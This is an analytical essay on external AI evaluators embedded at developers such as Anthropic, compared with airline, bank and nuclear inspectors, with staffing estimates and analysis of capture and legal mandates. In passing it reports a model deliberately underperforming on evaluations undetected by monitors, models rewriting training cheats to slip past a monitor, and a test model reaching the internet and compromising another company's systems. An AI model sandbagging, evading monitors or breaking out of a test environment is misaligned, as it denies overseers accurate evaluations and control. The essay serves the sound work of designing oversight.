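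A company's risk review can seem better supported than it is. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models automating research and development was very low, partly because its Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Its models had reached top scores on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the survey's size and the framing of its questions, and noted that people had answered similar surveys unreliably in METR's own earlier research.

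METR could say this because it saw more than the public did. Anthropic had given it both the full and the redacted drafts of a 2025 report on sabotage risk, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator with both versions can tell readers whether the redacted parts matter.

Companies have a legal reason to show outsiders little about release decisions, because a court can order them to hand over papers they have shared with an assessor. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, which had to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. Lawyers may therefore advise against giving evaluators the board's minutes. An evaluator who attends board meetings needs the minutes less and can also see whether executives follow the written procedure.

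### Four ways to miss a problem

The FAA's office at United had too few inspectors to make all its required visits. At an AI developer, a similar shortage would mainly leave material unread. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag, expects METR's six people to "spend most of its capacity just keeping up" with what Anthropic's staff produce. The Hugging Face investigation suggests he has a point. It covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages that agents posted to a shared board, and the AI tools that helped read them cost roughly $400,000. An embedded team that has to respond to incidents first, as United's inspectors did, may have little time to look for the next one.

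Overseers may also be in the wrong part of the company. JPMorgan's examiners paid less attention to its Chief Investment Office because they considered it a careful investor. The summer's breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic began during cybersecurity tests, as did one at Meta, where a badly configured test let a model reach the internet and compromise another company's systems. Most outsiders would have considered those tests a safeguard. Embedded evaluators will naturally spend their time with the safety staff, who invite them in and share their technical vocabulary, and they will need a reason to visit other teams.

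At Davis-Besse, the resident inspectors saw the rust but didn't understand it, although the NRC had warned plants about that kind of corrosion years earlier. An inspector at an AI developer may lack knowledge that nobody has. OpenAI found that Astra, when prompted to, could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught by the monitors meant to detect it. An evaluator who saw a low score would have to decide whether the model lacked the ability or was hiding it, with no specialist at headquarters to ask. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits by how much confidence they justify. Only at the highest of its four levels could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

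Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors understood many of its problems but attached no consequences to their warnings. Anthropic responded better to one of METR's findings, taking less than 24 hours to fix the fault that hid subagents. But METR's public account describes no procedure for cases where the company refuses to act. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee be accountable for the company's response, and that serious disputes go to its board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They also want developers to publish which recommendations they accept, with a timetable, and why they reject the rest. Publishing this would give managers a reason to act that Silicon Valley Bank's confidential findings did not, but it would not oblige them to act.

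### Access by default and private interviews

An evaluator who has access only on request must know that a document exists, ask for it and wait while someone decides whether to share it. The request also shows the company what the evaluator is looking for. If the company delays or refuses, the evaluator has to explain why the document matters, often without having read it.

With access by default, the evaluator can read around a subject and come across things that nobody thought to mention, and the company must deliberately withhold anything it wants to keep out. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company grant any request for relevant information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator the reason. The evaluator would then also learn something from a pattern of refusals.

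The Hugging Face investigation shows the limits of relying on requests for information. METR and Redwood asked OpenAI how it had put together the data they were analysing, and asked for a fuller set of transcripts because the first had gaps. OpenAI cooperated, but the investigators had to notice the gaps themselves, and they still could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

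Open access can expose a company's private information, because an internal messaging channel may mix safety discussions with a colleague's medical news and next year's product strategy, and these are hard to separate. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest limiting evaluators to the access that comparable employees have, and logging what they open. The logs protect trade secrets, but they could also show the company what the evaluators are investigating as clearly as a written request would. As a compromise, the company's security staff could hold the logs and consult them only if they suspect misuse, so that the team under assessment never sees them.

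Documents and systems leave out what employees know but haven't written down. An engineer may know that a monitor produces so many false alarms that everyone ignores it. If a manager or company lawyer sits in on the interview, the engineer has to consider how the answer might affect their next performance review, and the evaluator can't tell whether a short answer means there is no problem. Charnock and colleagues also warn that staff may move sensitive conversations to places evaluators can't see.

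Privacy has to cover who spoke to evaluators as well as what they said. If evaluators speak to only three people before publishing a finding about a monitor, the company can guess who told them. Speaking to sixty, including many who have nothing to report, makes guessing much harder. OpenAI's lists of approved employees and its procedure for confirming what an employee has said make this privacy harder to protect. After three dismissals, employees may be unwilling to talk even if the procedure is fair.

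Unsupervised interviews can also mislead evaluators, since an employee may have a grudge or may have misunderstood a system that another team runs. Evaluators can check what they hear against logs and documents, which is another reason access to systems and staff should go together.

### What airline inspectors can count on

A principal inspector's influence comes largely from the airline's need for a certificate. An AI developer needs no comparable permission to train a model or let its agents work freely on its own code, but the licence Wills proposes would introduce such a requirement.

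Officials would hesitate to revoke a company-wide licence over a faulty monitor, because doing so would close a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A law could instead require narrower approvals, like those that give the FAA its everyday influence over airlines. For example, a developer might need approval before giving its AI agents access to the systems that hold model weights. An overseer who doubted the safeguards could withhold that approval without stopping the company's other work.

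Airline inspectors also have detailed written standards, including FAA questionnaires and scoring rules that specify what to ask and how to rate an answer. AI developers write most of their own safety frameworks, and standards for outside assessment are still immature. A legislature or regulator could fix part of this now by requiring that monitoring cover every agent with access to sensitive systems, that companies keep complete logs for a set period, and that a person review serious alerts within a set number of hours. Inspectors could check compliance with each of these requirements without new research.

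It is harder to decide how good a monitor has to be. Anthropic found that its monitoring reliably caught about 90 percent of known cases in which a model cheated during training. When it let a model rewrite the cheats while reading the monitor's reasoning, about 40 percent of those tested scored below the monitor's threshold for severe cases. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard. It may be, but nobody can say which figure better predicts what a more capable model would do next year. Setting a legal minimum of 90 percent would not settle that question, which needs research.

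Researchers also need to determine whether the evidence available to overseers will remain useful. In METR's experiments, monitors caught an average of 52 percent of bad behaviour without access to the agents' written reasoning and 80 percent with it. A law could guarantee overseers access to this reasoning but could not ensure that it stays informative. OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than its predecessor at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning.

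Third, inspectors have decades of accident and incident reports. A principal inspector estimating how often a fault will recur can draw on thousands of flights and on records from other airlines. An AI overseer filling in the same scoring table would have a few known breaches from one summer and would not know how many similar tests had ended without a breach. A law can require reports of incidents and near misses, including each time a barrier stops an agent from leaving its test environment. Near misses are probably frequent enough to produce useful figures within a year or two, but figures on serious accidents would take far longer.

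The reports would be comparable only if companies counted the same things. METR reviewed several developers and found that they differ in how thoroughly they track the internal use of computing power. A company that keeps poor records would report fewer incidents than a careful rival, just as an airline with no inspectors would report fewer than one that has them.

### How many people one developer would need

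Six evaluators is a generous number by the simplest measure, examiners per employee. GAO counted about 720 examiners at the OCC's 20 large banks. If those banks' share of all bank employees matched their share of bank assets, they had about 1.1 million employees and roughly 0.6 examiners per thousand. JPMorgan had 65 examiners on site and about 260,000 employees worldwide in 2012, or 0.25 per thousand.

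For the FAA, only a minimum ratio of inspectors to airline employees can be estimated. Delta has three supervisory principals, and the old staffing guide implies another nine inspectors. That makes 12 for about 100,000 employees, or 0.12 per thousand, though the real figure is probably several times higher. A nuclear plant with two resident inspectors and 500 to 1,000 workers has two to four per thousand, not counting visiting specialists.

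METR's ratio depends on Anthropic's headcount, and the headcounts used here are assumptions. Six evaluators would be 2 per thousand employees if Anthropic had 3,000 employees and 1 per thousand if it had 6,000. The lower ratio would still be four times JPMorgan's in 2012.

The comparison makes METR's position look better than it is, because much of the work its staff must follow is done by AI agents. A developer could double its number of agents in a month without hiring anyone. Bank examiners also receive standard reports and can draw on the bank's internal auditors, while METR has to design many of its own tests.

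Counting the work gives a better estimate than counting employees. Suppose that one developer needs the three kinds of assessment that Charnock and colleagues regard as the minimum, along with somebody to investigate incidents, write public reports and follow daily events. The amounts of work below are assumptions, tied to past assignments where there are any:

- Testing the monitoring of internal agents takes 9 person-weeks, and the team repeats it every quarter. METR and Redwood spent 6 person-weeks on OpenAI's monitoring.
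- Testing the limits on what agents can reach takes the same. Charnock and colleagues know of no trial of this kind.
- One study a year of how training affects a model's behaviour takes 104 person-weeks, about the same as Apollo's pilot with six people over four months.
- Each incident takes three people four weeks, and there are four a year.
- Each quarterly report takes 8 person-weeks.
- Two people spend all their time reading, attending meetings and talking to staff.

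If each person has 40 useful weeks a year, after holidays, training and administration, the total of 336 person-weeks requires about nine people. Changing the assumptions gives these results:

| Assumption | Person-weeks a year | People, rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| The three minimum assessments only | 176 | 5 |
| All the work listed above | 336 | 9 |
| One incident a month, not one a quarter | 432 | 11 |
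| Two training studies a year | 440 | 11 |
| Monitoring and limits tested every month | 480 | 12 |
| The last three changes together | 680 | 17 |

The frequency of testing matters more than any other choice. It depends on how quickly the developer changes its systems, and Charnock and colleagues think findings about monitoring go out of date fairly soon. AI tools could take over some of the reading, but they made many mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation, and halving the two-person job would save only one person. The estimate leaves out hardware security, biological risks and the company's general management, so a team with a bank supervisor's full remit would be larger.

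A team of nine is small for a company that spends billions on computing, but even teams of that size would be hard to staff because there are few people to hire. Nine evaluators at each of six developers would total 54, more than METR's full-time staff, and 17 at each would total 102. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still had fewer than 50 this autumn.

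Money is less of an obstacle. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so nine evaluators would cost $9 million a year. The $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August would pay them for nearly eight years, or pay teams of nine at six developers for a little over a year. Computing would cost extra, but four investigations a year at the price of the Hugging Face one would add only $1.6 million.

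### Capture in a small field

The people who could fill these teams mostly know each other already. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years there. She told TIME that she wanted a neutral organisation to develop evaluations, and that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Former insiders like her can make demanding overseers, but they also have much in common with the people they oversee, because testing a frontier model is easiest to learn at a company that builds one.

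Leicht counts this familiarity as an advantage because evaluators, unlike NSA officials, can tell what is a joke at a developer and what is serious. But Kwak attributes cultural capture to the same kind of closeness, which would probably sometimes work against the public at AI developers too.

Evaluators may sympathise more with the safety staff than with the company. An evaluator with friends on the safety team may be willing to criticise executives but reluctant to write that the team's monitoring is poor. Evaluators and safety staff may also have the same worries and overlook the same dangers. An outsider with a background in industrial accidents or fraud might take longer to understand the models but ask sooner why one person can switch off a monitor.

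Pay also gives evaluators a reason to go easy on the developer. A nonprofit can pay more than the civil service, but it can't offer shares in a company that is preparing to go public. An evaluator who wants a better-paid job has only a few possible employers, and the most obvious is the developer they already work inside. The research on bank regulators found little sign that they go easy on future employers, but this may not hold for AI evaluators, because there are many banks and an examiner who has annoyed one can apply to another.

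The most distinctive problem is that reviewers depend on the company they review. Reuters reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Such a company can time its invitations and decline to renew an arrangement without giving a reason. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer whose consent is required may agree to a review more readily when it expects a good result. They also discuss exit clauses, which would let a company withdraw before evaluators published their findings. These clauses might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they would deprive the public of the reports it most needs.

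METR's record so far is somewhat reassuring. It publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and five months later Anthropic gave it desks and laptops. It probably helps that a company that expelled METR would have trouble finding an equally credible replacement, and that everybody would notice. However, METR has not yet had to tell the public that its host should stop a valuable training run, which would be a harder test of its independence than criticising the reasoning in a document.

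Donations protect evaluators from the commercial pressure that Anthropic's payments to Accenture create. But an organisation that depends on a few donors may share their blind spots, or find it awkward to report that a danger they fund work on is smaller than they believe. Raising money from more sources would help, though a levy on developers, paid into a fund they do not control, would help more.

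### Which remedies would work with so few firms

Several safeguards from other industries would work at AI developers with little change. Evaluators can disclose their investments, past employers and close friendships, and keep records of why they dropped a concern. Colleagues who work outside the company can also reread the embedded team's findings, as Charnock et al. suggest. This takes few resources and gives the findings at least one reader who isn't in daily contact with the people under review.

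Comparing companies also works, although the results are harder to keep anonymous. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start operating on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The four companies answered a detailed questionnaire and gave METR non-public information, and METR could publish without their approval. A dedicated team might learn from such a survey that its company's habits are unusual, as bank examiners did from horizontal examinations. But the public version left out some supporting context without marking each omission, and with only four companies, a careful reader could often guess which one an anonymous criticism was about.

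Rotation works much less well. Moving an evaluator from Anthropic to OpenAI would break up friendships, but the evaluator would take knowledge of Anthropic's unreleased models to its closest rival. Charnock and colleagues propose a cooling-off period before evaluators may join a competitor of the company they assessed, and a company might reasonably want the same wait before they inspect a competitor. Bank examiners move between competitors, but they are public officials who can be prosecuted for revealing a bank's secrets. A law could make evaluators subject to prosecution too, which might make companies more willing to accept rotation.

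Even then, rotation requires qualified replacements. If METR is the only organisation with a company's highest level of access, rotating staff means replacing six people who know the systems with six colleagues who don't, and who may have trained under them. Random assignment, which worked in Gujarat as part of a larger reform, has no effect when there is only one qualified candidate.

Long cooling-off periods would also shrink the pool of candidates, since a researcher might decline an assignment that barred them from working for any developer for two years afterward. Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everybody with past ties to a developer would be impractical and undesirable, and would rely mainly on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. That is sensible for now, but readers who learn that an evaluator used to work with the people under review still have to decide how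 much to discount the findings.

The most useful remedy is therefore to train more evaluators, including people from accident investigation, security and auditing. A larger pool would later make it possible to rotate evaluators and assign them at random, and some of the recruits would have no friends at the companies.

### Whether a legal mandate would make evaluators more independent

Leicht agrees that evaluators' familiarity with the companies may make them more lenient, but thinks the problem is much worse while the companies can choose whether to admit them. If the government required access, evaluators could risk losing some goodwill, because a company they had offended could not deny them entry. He expects them to become more adversarial as they get used to their official position.

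The argument is strong on the evaluator's dependence on the host. An evaluator who may lose access has a reason to soften every report, and a mandate removes that reason. A mandate would also help the companies that now cooperate voluntarily. They run legal and reputational risks by letting outsiders look for faults, as Charnock and colleagues point out, while a rival that lets nobody in avoids those risks. This may be partly why Anthropic (2026) called in June for a law requiring developers to engage external evaluators, disclose incidents and answer to the government.

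A mandate does less if the company still picks the evaluator. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "retain" a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks. The law requires the company to give the auditor access, but the company still decides whether to hire the same auditor the next year. To get the benefit that Leicht expects, a law would have to let someone else assign the evaluators and stop the company from dismissing them.

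A mandate might also make staff more guarded. Anthropic now encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to a colleague. If an evaluator's notes could lead to a penalty, the company's lawyers would probably want to prepare employees for interviews. Giving evaluators the right to speak to staff in private and protecting staff from retaliation would help, but staff would still speak somewhat less freely.

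No law would prevent capture through friendship and shared outlook. The principal inspector at Southwest had a secure federal job and full legal powers, and still let the overdue aircraft fly. Leicht accepts that this social form of capture would remain, and that evaluators would keep some blind spots even with rotation and a larger field. The government would therefore have to oversee the evaluators, which he calls an open problem. The officials overseeing them would need enough expertise to notice when an evaluator had become too lenient, and they would come from the same small pool of experts.
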